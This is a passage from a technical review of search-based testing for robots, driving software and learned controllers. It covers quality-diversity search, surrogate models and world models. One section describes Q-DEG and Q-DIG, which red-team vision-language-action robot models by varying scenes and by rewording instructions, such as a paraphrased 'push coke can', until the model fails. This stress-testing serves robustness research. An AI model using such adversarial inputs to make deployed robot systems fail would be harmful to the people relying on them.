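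Their own algorithm, CMA-MAE, compares each scenario with a threshold t that rises gradually. Every cell has its own threshold. A scenario's score is

Δ = f − t,

and if f is greater than t, the threshold changes to

t ← (1 − α)t + αf,

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the threshold never moves and the method behaves like CMA-ES. With α = 1 it behaves essentially like CMA-ME.

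Suppose α is 0.1, thresholds start at 0, and the search keeps finding scenarios in one cell that each make the system fail in 75% of runs. The first scenario scores 0.75 and raises the cell's threshold to 0.075, so the second scores 0.675. After n scenarios, the threshold is 0.75 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), and the next scenario scores 0.75 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Earlier finds in the cell | Threshold | Score of the next find |
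|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0.443 |
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.262 |
| 20 | 0.659 | 0.091 |

The twelfth and later finds in a cell score lower than a scenario in an empty cell, even one that makes the system fail only 25% of the time. The distribution therefore shifts towards less explored cells. With α = 1, the second find would already have scored zero.

The rule also makes the search spread out when every scenario has the same fitness. The most visited cells then have the highest thresholds, so scenarios in rarely visited cells score best. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove this for any constant fitness, provided that α lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the thresholds start below that constant.

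As a side effect, a scenario that beats the threshold can replace a more severe elite. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) points out that programs must therefore store the best scenarios separately.

### Shared control of a robot arm

In the joystick study, the robot infers from the person's joystick movements which bottle on a table they want, and helps the arm towards it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis varied the positions of two or three bottles and the path of a simulated user, who steers straight for the goal but deviates by up to 5 centimetres at each of five points. They measured a scenario's quality as the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, up to 10 seconds. They tried three grids of about 2,500 cells each. One axis was always the distance between the user's bottle and the nearest other one. The second was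 either the total deviation in the user's path or an estimate of how rational the user's inputs were.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran MAP-Elites, CMA-ES and uniform random sampling for five trials each per grid, with 10,000 scenarios per trial. The table shows the share of cells filled, followed by the QD-score.

| Grid | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, 2 bottles | 22.3%; 3,464 | 24.8%; 4,540 | 62.8%; 10,128 |
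| Distance and deviation, 2 bottles | 48.4%; 7,782 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 63.0%; 11,216 |
| Distance and deviation, 3 bottles | 41.9%; 7,586 | 34.5%; 7,265 | 57.4%; 11,204 |

Random sampling did badly because sampling parameters evenly doesn't spread the resulting features evenly. When each of the five deviations is random, their total is nearly always moderate, so scenarios with an almost perfect user are rare. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this behaviour space distortion.

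A cell counts as filled even if the robot quickly reached the right bottle, so these percentages don't measure failure coverage. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average time per cell. On the first grid, this is about 6.4 seconds for MAP-Elites, 6.2 for random sampling and 7.3 for CMA-ES. CMA-ES also has the highest average on the other two grids. MAP-Elites did best because it filled more cells, but its scenarios were on average less severe than those of CMA-ES.

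The more persuasive result is a failure nobody had expected. When one bottle stood closely behind the other and the user wanted the far one, the arm stopped at the near one, even though the user steered almost perfectly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the robot's cost function, which drops near any bottle and so makes the robot too confident that the user wants the one it is passing. Removing that drop fixed the problem. The simulated user also contributed by pushing more gently near each point on its path. A real user who pushed at full strength would have freed the arm, but would have had to work against the robot to do so.

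### Learned controllers

Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and MDPFuzz, a testing tool that also rewards a kind of novelty by keeping scenarios whose sequences of states look unfamiliar. The controllers had to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), walk on two legs over obstacles (Bipedal Walker), and fetch and deliver a passenger on a grid map (Taxi). Each method was run ten times, with 5,000 tests per run. MAP-Elites used the controller's total reward as its quality measure and searched for scenarios where it was low. The table gives the number of failing scenarios relative to random testing.

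| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that quality diversity finds more diverse faults. Mazouni and colleagues measured fault diversity by counting the cells of a 50 × 50 grid that contained at least one failure. On this measure, MAP-Elites and novelty search clearly beat random testing only on Lunar Lander, by 189% and 138%. That task has two parameters, the horizontal and vertical parts of the initial push on the spacecraft, so 5,000 tests are enough to try every combination of 70 evenly spaced values of each, without any search.

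A second measure, the spread of the states in which failed runs ended, gave a different result. On Lunar Lander, the two diversity methods did up to 30% worse than random testing. Both methods searched for variety in the spacecraft's position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the methods found many different first landings, after which the spacecraft often crashed on the same edge of the terrain. A developer could count these as many failures or one, depending on whether the first landing or the final crash matters more.

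The study also tests the argument about missing slopes. Novelty search ignores the reward, and its results varied widely between runs. MAP-Elites, which uses the reward, was steadier and beat random testing on all three tasks. Mazouni and colleagues therefore recommend methods that balance quality and novelty. The results suggest that the reward provided some slope, even though the verdict was only pass or fail.

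### Driving software

BehAVExplor, the tool of Cheng, Zhou and Xie, tests Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. It looks for collisions, for contact with illegal lines such as a double yellow line or a kerb, and for trips that don't reach the destination. Its measure of difference comes from the car's recorded movement:

1. Cut the trace into overlapping one-second windows and compute statistics for each, such as the mean and variance of the speed.
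2. Group similar windows into ten clusters with k-means, so that each trace becomes a sequence of cluster labels.
3. Compare two sequences position by position. The distance is the share of positions that differ, with any extra length counted as different.

The tool keeps a new passing scenario as a future parent if its distance from every stored one exceeds 0.4, or if it came closer to a violation than its parent did. It records failing scenarios but doesn't use them as parents. Selecting for variety alone would fill the archive with harmless scenarios, so each parent also has an "energy" that rises when its offspring fail or come closer to failing. Parents with more energy get more offspring.

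Cheng and colleagues ran each tool five times for 12 hours in each of four driving situations. They compared their tool, BehAVExplor, with AVFuzzer, which uses a genetic algorithm to look for dangerous scenarios; SAMOTA, a search that uses surrogates; random mutation; and BehAVExplor with its variety guidance switched off. They sorted the violations by hand into 16 types according to what the car did and why. The table shows the average number of violations per run, followed by the average number of types.

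| Situation | BehAVExplor | Without variety guidance | AVFuzzer | SAMOTA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across a junction | 63.6; 9.4 | 68.8; 6.0 | 33.8; 6.8 | 27.2; 4.2 | 37.8; 6.2 |
| Left turn | 78.0; 8.0 | 87.8; 4.6 | 48.4; 5.8 | 38.8; 4.4 | 34.4; 4.8 |
| Following a lane | 50.2; 5.6 | 58.8; 4.0 | 29.8; 3.6 | 13.6; 1.8 | 15.6; 4.4 |
| Changing lanes | 51.6; 5.6 | 66.0; 3.4 | 44.6; 5.2 | 13.6; 3.4 | 38.6; 4.8 |

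(The published total for BehAVExplor in the last row is 61.6, but its three components add up to 51.6. With the corrected figure, its average lead over AVFuzzer falls from 62% to 55%.)

The best evidence for searching for variety in any of these studies comes from the version of the tool without variety guidance, which was guided only by danger. It found more violations than the full tool in every situation, but fewer types, because it kept finding the same kinds of violation. It also found fewer types than random mutation did, although it found between 1.7 and 3.8 times as many violations.

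Across all its runs, BehAVExplor found all 16 types, AVFuzzer 12, random mutation 10 and SAMOTA 8. In one type that only BehAVExplor found, the car stopped for an oncoming vehicle during a left turn and then suddenly pulled out in front of it. These counts depend on the judgement of the people who built the tool. Nearly two thirds of the violations BehAVExplor found were trips that didn't reach the destination, for instance because the car stayed behind a slow vehicle instead of overtaking. These failures are much less serious defects than collisions.

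### Q-DEG: varying the scene for a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Q-DEG to find scenes in which such a model fails. Q-DEG keeps the instruction the same and varies 25 parameters, which set the positions of the objects on the table, the camera's position and angle, the light's position, and the colours of the table background and of reflections. The search uses CMA-MAE with α = 0.1.

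1. CMA-ES proposes eight scenes.
2. A repair program corrects scenes that no longer fit the instruction. If the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate and a proposal puts the two far apart, the program moves the objects just enough to make them neighbours again. It solves a mixed-integer quadratic program, which here means finding the valid scene with the smallest squared distance from the proposal. The search subtracts that squared distance from the scene's score.
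3. The model attempts the task four times in each scene. The share of failed attempts is the scene's quality, except that four failures out of four count as zero. Such a scene may be impossible, and it provides no successful run for later training.
4. The program reads the activations of the model's last layer before the one that produces actions, at the start of each attempt. These 1,024 to 4,096 numbers form the policy embedding, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the model's first impression of the scene. PCA reduces it to two numbers, which pick a cell in a 100 × 100 grid.
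5. The scene's score is its quality minus the cell's threshold. CMA-ES adapts to the scores and the threshold rises.
6. If no scene in a batch has a positive score, CMA-ES restarts from the worst-failing scene of a randomly chosen cell.

With four attempts, quality can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so many scenes would tie if the search compared them directly with the elite. The gradual threshold breaks these ties. It doesn't help where the model always succeeds or always fails, because quality there is 0 and the thresholds also start at 0. The theorem about flat fitness requires them to start below 0.

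The quality estimate is also noisy because it uses only four attempts. If the model fails in a scene 5% of the time, there is a 19% chance that it fails at least once in four attempts and the scene counts as adversarial. If it fails 90% of the time, there is a 66% chance that it fails all four and the scene counts as worthless.

Zhao and colleagues tested three models, π₀-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅, on the ten pick-and-place tasks of LIBERO-Spatial. All three succeed in over 96% of attempts in the default scenes. They compared Q-DEG with randomisation, which sampled scenes close to the default ones, and plain CMA-ES, which searched only for a high failure rate. Each method had 3,200 attempts, enough for 800 scenes, and all of them found hundreds of scenes in which a model sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Plain CMA-ES found roughly as many of these scenes as Q-DEG, but its scenes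 clustered around a few configurations. Q-DEG found the most on π₀.₅, the hardest model to make fail. Its scenes were also the most diverse for all three models, measured by how differently an image-recognition network represented their first frames.

Varied scenes were easy to generate, but it was harder to find varied scenes near the limit of what the model could do. When Zhao and colleagues sampled every parameter uniformly across its full range, the scenes were diverse, but the models failed every attempt in most of them. The average number of usable scenes was 0 for π₀-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π₀.₅.

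It is less clear that Q-DEG finds different kinds of failure. The policy embedding describes how the model represents the scene before the arm moves, and the image comparison describes how the scene looks. Neither records whether the arm missed the bowl, grasped the wrong one or knocked it over. The threshold's contribution is also unclear. If 800 scenes were spread evenly over 10,000 cells, only about 30 would land in a cell that was already occupied. CMA-ES samples tend to cluster, so the real number was probably higher, but some of the variety may come from the restarts.

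Zhao and colleagues also measured variety by how much it helped in training. For each method, they trained each model further on its own successful runs in the scenes that method had found. They then tested the model on the default scenes and on a held-back set of scenes from each of the three methods. The table shows the average success rate over these four sets.

| Model | Before | After randomisation | After CMA-ES | After Q-DEG |
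|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG had the best average for every model, although its lead over CMA-ES on π₀.₅ was small. The largest single gain was on π₀.₅, whose success rate on Q-DEG's held-out scenes rose from 38.0% to 81.8%. On π₀-FAST, success on Q-DEG's scenes rose only from 54.8% to 56.1%, while success on the default scenes fell from 96.8% to 89.6%. The study also included trials on a real robot arm.

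### Q-DIG: varying the instruction

Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with Q-DEG's, introduced Q-DIG in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*. It rewords the instruction without changing the scene. In one example, a robot obeys "push coke can" but misses the can when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

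The archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as slang, rare vocabulary or needless adverbs. A vision-language model receives a stored instruction, an image of the scene and a target style, and writes new versions. The robot's model attempts the task with each version, and a language model judges which style that version really has. An instruction's quality is p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate, so quality is highest when the robot succeeds half the time. Srikanth and colleagues chose this over the plain failure rate because the most damaging instructions tend to be ones that nobody would give.

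The researchers compared Q-DIG with plain rephrasing and with Embodied Red Teaming, an earlier method that shows a language model instructions that caused failures and asks for more. Over four repetitions on two sets of simulated tasks, Q-DIG's instructions differed most from one another and from the original, and had the highest p(1 − p). The last result is expected because Q-DIG optimises that quantity. People in a user study also judged its instructions more natural. As with Q-DEG, the variety is in the input, so eight styles of wording could all make the arm miss the can in the same way.

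On LIBERO-Spatial, the task set used for Q-DEG, the robot's models could identify the task from the first image alone and solved it without using the instruction. Srikanth and colleagues therefore used LIBERO-Goal, where ten different tasks start from the same scene.

### Someone has to choose the features

All of these methods find variety only in what the tester measures. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* calls describing behaviour the most challenging part of novelty search. Mazouni and colleagues repeated the Bipedal Walker test with four different pairs of features to describe behaviour. Depending on the pair, novelty search found anything from 20% fewer to 90% more failures than random testing. MAP-Elites varied less, finding from about 12% to 30% more.

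A search can still find a failure when its features are poorly chosen. In the joystick study, neither axis measured whether the bottles stood in line, but the search found that case because it filled the region of nearly perfect users. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest starting with plausible features, studying the failures and then adding new features such as alignment. Q-DEG avoids having to choose features by using the model's activations, but an engineer can't tell directly what a cell means. The two numbers it keeps also account for only about half of the variation in the embeddings.

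The choice of features also biases comparisons between methods. MAP-Elites should fill more cells of a grid than CMA-ES, because only MAP-Elites is designed to fill them. A measure independent of those features is a fairer test, and results on such measures are mixed. The advantage on Lunar Lander disappeared when Mazouni and colleagues looked at final states, but BehAVExplor kept its lead when people sorted the violations by cause.

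### Grids grow quickly, and every candidate costs a run

A grid with 50 intervals per feature has 2,500 cells for two features, 125,000 for three and 6.25 million for four. Most testers therefore use only two features, which is few for describing how a car can crash. To limit the number of cells, testers can start with large cells and divide them later, as Mouret and Clune did in a variant of their algorithm, or divide the space into a fixed number of irregular regions. Novelty search needs no grid, but Mouret and Clune note that it also works poorly when the space of behaviours is very large.

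The number of simulator runs is a harder limit. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) acknowledges that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. A joystick trial ran 10,000 scenarios in about 20 minutes on 100 parallel threads, because its simulator is fast. Sorokin and colleagues measured 30 seconds per test for emergency braking in CARLA and 320 seconds for a lane change in BeamNG.tech. Run one after another, 10,000 tests would take three and a half days at the first speed and 37 days at the second. The six-hour budget for the lane-change tests allowed only 70 runs, fewer than the 100 random scenarios with which MAP-Elites began in the joystick study.

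To waste fewer simulations, Vassiliades and Mouret propose generating new candidates from the region between two elites, because the elites of different cells tend to have similar parameters. BehAVExplor needed only 12 hours per run, which shows that a search for variety can also work with a slow simulator. But these methods all have to simulate a scenario before they can discard it, and many scenarios turn out to be harmless or familiar.

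## The case for searching where a model predicts failure

A surrogate lets a tester discard a scenario without simulating it, which is useful because failures are rare and simulations are slow. At the 1.4% failure rate that Xu and colleagues measured for their parking controller, random testing would need about 70 runs to find each failure. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* describes a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes per simulation, so 500 runs take about a month. Advocates therefore argue that testers should simulate the scenarios most likely to fail. Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* that test engineers already do this when they concentrate on high-risk situations. Biagiola and Tonella add in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents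 with Surrogate Models* that a controller can pass random tests and look safer than it is, because those tests were unlikely to expose a failure.

The argument works only if outcomes follow a pattern that a model can learn, and if learning it takes fewer simulation runs than the model later saves.

### The loop

Most methods follow some version of this procedure:

1. Run an initial set of scenarios, or take finished runs from an existing log.
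2. Fit the surrogate to the scenarios and their results.
3. Search for scenarios with a high predicted risk, using only the surrogate.
4. Run the best candidates in the simulator and let the oracle decide which ones fail.
5. Add the new results to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The time savings come from step 3. Xu and colleagues scored 3,000 scenarios with ten world models in about 30 seconds. Simulating every scenario at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours.

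*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* sorted 14 methods by how they use their surrogates. In seven, the surrogate alone guides the search, and the real system runs only at the end to check the results. Four use several surrogates and run the simulator when the predictions differ widely. Three use the surrogate only to remove poor candidates. The review concludes that every automatically built surrogate among the 14 improves during the search, but Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, whose method is one of the 14, mention refitting only as future work. DreamTest also leaves out step 5, since it fits its model once, to the controller's training log.

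### Predicting the fitness score

The most direct surrogate is a fitness regressor, which predicts a scenario's fitness from its parameters. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues built three for PeVi, an industrial system that uses a camera to warn drivers of pedestrians in the dark or in bad weather. Each scenario had five parameters: the car's speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. One regressor predicted the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, another the pedestrian's smallest distance from the area where PeVi must give a red alert, and the third the shortest time to collision.

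To train these neural networks, they simulated 1,000 scenarios spread widely over the search domain. They trained on 800 and tested on the other 200, rotating the groups until every scenario had been used for testing. The best networks explained 99%, 84% and 89% of the variation in the three scores.

Each network also comes with an error margin ε, chosen so that the true score lies within F̂ ± ε in 95% of cases, where F̂ is the prediction. Lower scores mean more danger, so F̂ − ε is the optimistic value for someone looking for failures and F̂ + ε the pessimistic one. The search is a modified NSGA-II with a population of ten:

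1. Breed ten children, predict their scores and pool them with the ten parents, which the simulator has already scored.
2. Rank the pool, using the optimistic values for the children. If a scenario with simulated scores comes first, move it to the next population, because no child should be able to beat it.
3. If an unsimulated child comes first, simulate the child with the best pessimistic ranking, replace its predictions with the results and rank again.
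4. Stop when the next population has ten members. Discard the children that never needed a simulation.

Suppose distance were the only score and the closest simulated scenario came within 0.8 metres. If the model predicts 1.5 ± 0.4 metres for a child scenario, the search can put off simulating it, because the distance should be at least 1.1 metres. A child scenario with a prediction of 1.0 ± 0.4 metres needs to be simulated, because it might come within 0.6 metres.

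Ben Abdessalem and colleagues prove that this procedure selects the same scenarios as full simulation would, provided that no true score is better than its optimistic prediction. They estimate a 97.5% chance that this condition holds in each generation, but that figure applies to only one score of one scenario. Ten children have 30 predicted scores, and if the errors were independent, all 30 would stay within the bound only 47% of the time (0.975³⁰). A score outside the bound doesn't always change the selection, so the procedure may still match full simulation more often than that.

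The surrogates modestly reduced the number of simulations needed per generation, from 10 to 7.9. At about two minutes per simulation, a 150-minute budget allows nine or ten generations instead of seven or eight. The researchers ran each search 40 times and compared the hypervolume, the volume of the score space that a search's best scenarios dominate. The search with surrogates had a higher average after about 50 minutes, but the difference from plain NSGA-II was not statistically significant. Its worst run was much better than NSGA-II's worst run, which matters to a team that can run the search only once. It also did significantly better than random search from 30 minutes onwards. Since plain NSGA-II came close to the same result, most of that lead probably comes from the genetic search rather than the surrogates.

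The comparison also leaves out training time. At two minutes each, the 1,000 training runs take about 33 hours, or 13 times the search budget. That time can be worthwhile if a team uses the networks many times. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues recommend their method to engineers who often change PeVi and must retest it, but those changes can make the networks out of date.

The searches did find scenarios that were useful in practice. In some, PeVi missed a pedestrian directly in front of the car or reacted only just before the collision. An expert at the company confirmed that manual testing had not produced these cases.

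### Skipping a run when the interval is decisive

*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) uses a prediction interval to decide whether to run a test. A test's fitness is zero or more if it passes and negative if it fails. The surrogate predicts this fitness as F̂, and its average error on held-out runs is e. If the whole interval from F̂ − e to F̂ + e lies on one side of zero, the program accepts the predicted verdict without running the test. Otherwise, it runs the test and refits the surrogate with the result.

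With an error of 2, a prediction of 8 gives the interval from 6 to 10, which is a clear pass. A prediction of −1 gives the interval from −3 to 1, which includes both passing and failing values, so the test has to be run.

No single type of surrogate was best on every system, so the program trains seven types and always uses the one with the lowest current error. Jodat and colleagues tested this on 12 requirements for fast-running models in Simulink, a tool for modelling control systems. On average, 1.43% of the labels were wrong, against 1.99% for the most accurate single surrogate type. For one requirement, the program labelled 3,433 tests, 10 of them incorrectly. The most cautious single type made 6 errors but labelled only 1,045 tests in the same time.

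Jodat and colleagues use the labels to learn readable rules that describe when a system fails. Across 16 requirements, including some for an aircraft autopilot and a network router, the rules predicted new outcomes with 83% accuracy on average. Rules learned from random tests were significantly less accurate. None of the systems was a robot or a self-driving car.

The rule accepts a confident prediction of failure without a run, but a predicted failure doesn't prove a defect. When the goal is to find failures, a tester should therefore skip only the runs that the model confidently predicts will pass. The interval is also narrow, since about 42% of errors exceed the average error if they follow a normal distribution. This does little harm when predictions are far from zero, and the low error rates suggest that most were.

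### Gaussian processes

An average error is the same everywhere, although a prediction should be less certain far from any finished run. A Gaussian process, also called Kriging, gives each scenario its own uncertainty. It starts from the assumption that similar scenarios have similar scores. A common choice for the assumed covariance of two scenarios' scores is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

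where s is the spread of scores expected before any run, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After n runs with scores y, and ignoring noise, the predicted mean and variance for a new scenario x are

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m),

σ²(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

Here m is the average expected in advance, K is the n × n matrix of covariances between the finished runs, and k(x) is the list of covariances between x and each finished run.

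An acquisition rule then turns the mean and uncertainty into a choice of the next run. One common rule picks the scenario with the lowest value of

μ(x) − κσ(x),

where κ sets how much uncertainty counts. With κ = 0, the search always goes to the lowest predicted score. With a large κ, it goes to scenarios about which the model has little information.

Suppose the tester expects a smallest distance of 4 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and ℓ is 0.5 m/s. In the only finished run, the pedestrian walked at 1.0 m/s and the smallest distance was 1.2 metres.

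| Pedestrian's speed | Predicted distance | Uncertainty σ | Chance of less than 1 m | Rule's value, κ = 1 | Rule's value, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m/s | 1.53 m | 0.94 m | 29% | 0.59 | −1.29 |
| 2.0 m/s | 3.62 m | 1.98 m | 9% | 1.64 | −2.32 |

With κ = 1, the rule picks the speed close to the dangerous run. With κ = 3, it picks the speed further away, although the predicted distance there is much larger. (A negative value has no physical meaning and only serves to rank the scenarios.)

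The uncertainty estimate is reliable only if the assumed similarity between runs is accurate. If a pedestrian is visible at one starting time and hidden behind a van 0.2 seconds later, the score can jump where the model expects a smooth change. The calculation also becomes slow with many runs, because the work of inverting K grows with the cube of the number of runs. Xu and colleagues fitted their Gaussian processes to subsamples of 2,000 or 3,000 logged episodes for this reason or a similar one. In the comparison by Jodat and colleagues, the two Gaussian-process surrogates were among the types that the method with seven surrogates beat most clearly. But that comparison used the average error as the margin for every type, so it didn't test the main advantage of a Gaussian process.

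SAMOTA, a search method for driving systems, combines three types of surrogate: Gaussian processes, polynomial models, and radial basis function networks, which add up bell-shaped curves centred on points in the search domain. According to *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, it uses some surrogates to explore the whole search domain and others to refine the search within a small region.

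In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, SAMOTA found fewer violations than random mutation in three of the four driving situations, and fewer types of violation in all four. Cheng and colleagues developed a rival tool and may have tuned it more carefully than SAMOTA. Their results still show that a search guided by a surrogate can do worse than one with no guidance.

### Predicting pass or failure

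A surrogate can also directly predict whether a scenario will fail. NSGAII-DT, which Ben Abdessalem and others introduced in 2018, uses decision trees for this. A decision tree sorts scenarios into groups through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the car is faster than 2 m/s and whether the pedestrian starts within 3 seconds. If the group at the end of a branch is mostly failures, the conditions along that branch define a critical region. NSGAII-DT runs NSGA-II inside each critical region, builds a new tree from all the results and repeats.

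*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* reports a replication of the original study on a different system. The two papers share an author, but the replication's second and third authors, who carried it out, had not worked on the original.

| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | automated emergency braking | automated valet parking |
| Time per run | 1.2 minutes | 19 seconds |
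| Length of each search | 24 hours | 5 hours |
| Failures with plain NSGA-II | 411 | 639 |
| Failures with decision trees | 731 | 1,733 |

The trees increased the number of failures by a factor of 1.8 in the original study and 2.7 in the replication. At 19 seconds per run, a five-hour search can complete only about 950 runs, so the replication's totals probably combine several of its ten repetitions.

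Both studies count these failures as distinct, but they remove only exact copies. This favours NSGAII-DT, because a search confined to regions full of failures will produce many near-copies. Other measures replicated less well. In the original study, NSGAII-DT kept a higher hypervolume than NSGA-II until the end and spread its best scenarios more evenly. In the replication, the hypervolumes became equal and the spread was almost the same. The evidence therefore supports the claim that searching with decision trees finds more failures, but there is little evidence that it finds more kinds of failure.

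### Learning from the controller's training log

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues needed 33 hours of simulation to produce their training data. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward, already has such data in its training log. Jonathan Uesato and others proposed training a failure predictor on this log. The tester then uses the predictor to score many random scenarios and runs only those with the highest predicted risk.

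INDAGO uses the same kind of predictor but replaces the random scenarios with a search. Its classifier is a small neural network that estimates the probability that the controller will fail in a given scenario. It learns from logged scenarios, each labeled 1 if the controller failed and 0 if it passed. INDAGO then searches for scenarios with a high estimate, using either a genetic algorithm or a hill climber. In the version that Xu and colleagues describe, the search starts from failures in the log. The hill climber uses saliency, the rate at which the estimate changes with each parameter. If the estimate in the parking task is most sensitive to the car's heading, the hill climber changes the heading first. All generated scenarios must obey the limits used in training so that the task stays solvable. For example, no parked car may occupy the target slot.

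Biagiola and Tonella found 50% more failures with INDAGO than with Uesato's sampling on parking, humanoid walking and driving tasks. By their clustering measures, INDAGO's scenarios were about 78% more diverse and the resulting behaviour was 74% more diverse.

If INDAGO's search started from logged failures, part of the 50% may be rediscovery, whereas sampling has to discover new failing scenarios.

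The classifier also has few failures to learn from. The parking log contains 132 failures in 5,099 episodes, and many of these failures come from a less capable version of the controller. Training a controller well makes the log larger but leaves fewer examples of the mistakes the controller still makes.

### Predicting the course of a run

The surrogates described so far predict a score or a verdict directly from a scenario, without modeling what happens in between. Another approach is to learn how the system changes from one moment to the next, then use the learned model to predict a whole run.

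ARIsTEO, a testing tool for Simulink models, uses a simple equation to predict where a model will fail. In the version its developers entered in an annual competition for such tools, the equation computes each new output as a weighted sum of the two previous outputs and two earlier inputs. ARIsTEO fits the weights to a few runs of the Simulink model, uses the equation to search for an input that should cause a violation, and tests that input on the Simulink model. If the Simulink model doesn't fail, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the fit.

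*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* compares ARIsTEO's competition results over three years. Many of the results were stable. For example, ARIsTEO found a violation of one automatic gearbox requirement in every trial, after four or five simulations on average, and never found a violation of another. Nearly all the large changes had causes outside the search method. In 2020, ARIsTEO found a violation of a requirement about a group of cars following one another in all 50 trials, with a single simulation each, because someone had swapped two terms in the formula. After the correction, it found no violation in either of the next two years. The study therefore shows that the tool gives repeatable results and that an incorrect oracle can make a search look very successful. It doesn't show how much the surrogate contributes, since it includes no version of ARIsTEO without one.

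*GAS* (Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) builds a similar model of a complete vehicle, including its camera and neural network. In one example, a farm vehicle drives between two rows of crops, and taking and processing camera images uses over 99% of the simulation time. GAS first learns how far off the network's estimate of the vehicle's position tends to be at each true position and heading. It then fits a single polynomial that predicts the vehicle's next position and heading from the current ones and a random perception error. Applying the polynomial 100 times gives a ten-second run.

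From 10,000 such runs, Joshi and colleagues estimated the probability that the vehicle was still safe at each moment. The estimate agreed statistically with 1,000 full simulations at 99 of the 100 time steps. Producing the estimate took 8.5 hours, nearly all spent collecting training data, while the full simulations took 19.5 hours. Across five vehicles, the average speed-up was a factor of 3.7. The vehicle's state here consists of only two numbers, whereas a learned controller may react to camera images or dozens of joint positions.

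### How DreamTest imagines an episode

A world model can handle more complicated systems because a neural network learns both a compact description of the situation and how it changes. DreamTest, by Xu and colleagues, trains a world model on the controller's log, using the observation, action and reward recorded at every step as well as the scenario and final outcome that older surrogates rely on.

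The model's internal state has two parts. The memory h summarises the episode so far, and the latent vector z is a random sample that represents what the memory leaves uncertain. Given a new scenario c, the model imagines an episode as follows:

1. One network converts c into the starting memory h₀, and another gives a probability distribution from which the program draws z₀.
2. An action network predicts the controller's next action, such as a steering command, from h and z.
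3. A recurrent network computes the next memory from the old memory, the old z, the predicted action and an encoded copy of c. The copy keeps the shape of the road available when the imagined car reaches a bend.
4. The program draws the next z from a distribution that depends on the new memory.
5. Two further networks estimate the probability d̂ that the episode ends at this step and the probability ŷ that it ends in failure.
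6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

Neither the simulator nor the real controller runs during this process. The action network imitates the actions in the log, some of which come from earlier versions of the controller. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the action network with the real controller in future work.

During training, the model receives the logged observation at each step, but it has none when it simulates an episode. Training therefore adds a penalty for differences between the z the model predicts without the observation and the z it infers with it. For the humanoid and driving tasks, training also penalises these differences for predictions several steps ahead. The failure network learns only from the last step of each episode, because a car that later leaves the road may still be driving normally halfway through.

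The failure score must allow for uncertainty about when the episode ends. Let Sₜ be the probability that the episode is still running after step t:

Sₜ = (1 − d̂₁)(1 − d̂₂) … (1 − d̂ₜ), with S₀ = 1.

The probability that it ends exactly at step t is Sₜ₋₁d̂ₜ. The score of one imagined episode is the sum of the failure predictions weighted by these probabilities:

s = Σₜ Sₜ₋₁ d̂ₜ ŷₜ.

Any probability left over at the end goes to the last step. Suppose the model imagines three steps.

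| Step | Chance of ending now, if still running | Failure prediction | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.180 |

The score is 0.605. The last weight is 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 plus the remaining 0.09. Taking only the last prediction would give 0.4 and miss the likely crash at step 2. Taking the highest would give 0.9, even if the episode had almost no chance of ending at that step.

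Because z is random, the same scenario can produce different episodes. DreamTest generates several imagined episodes for each scenario and averages their scores. The average is useful only for ranking scenarios. It is not a calibrated probability, because the training data contain a deliberately increased share of failures.

### How accurately DreamTest predicts failure

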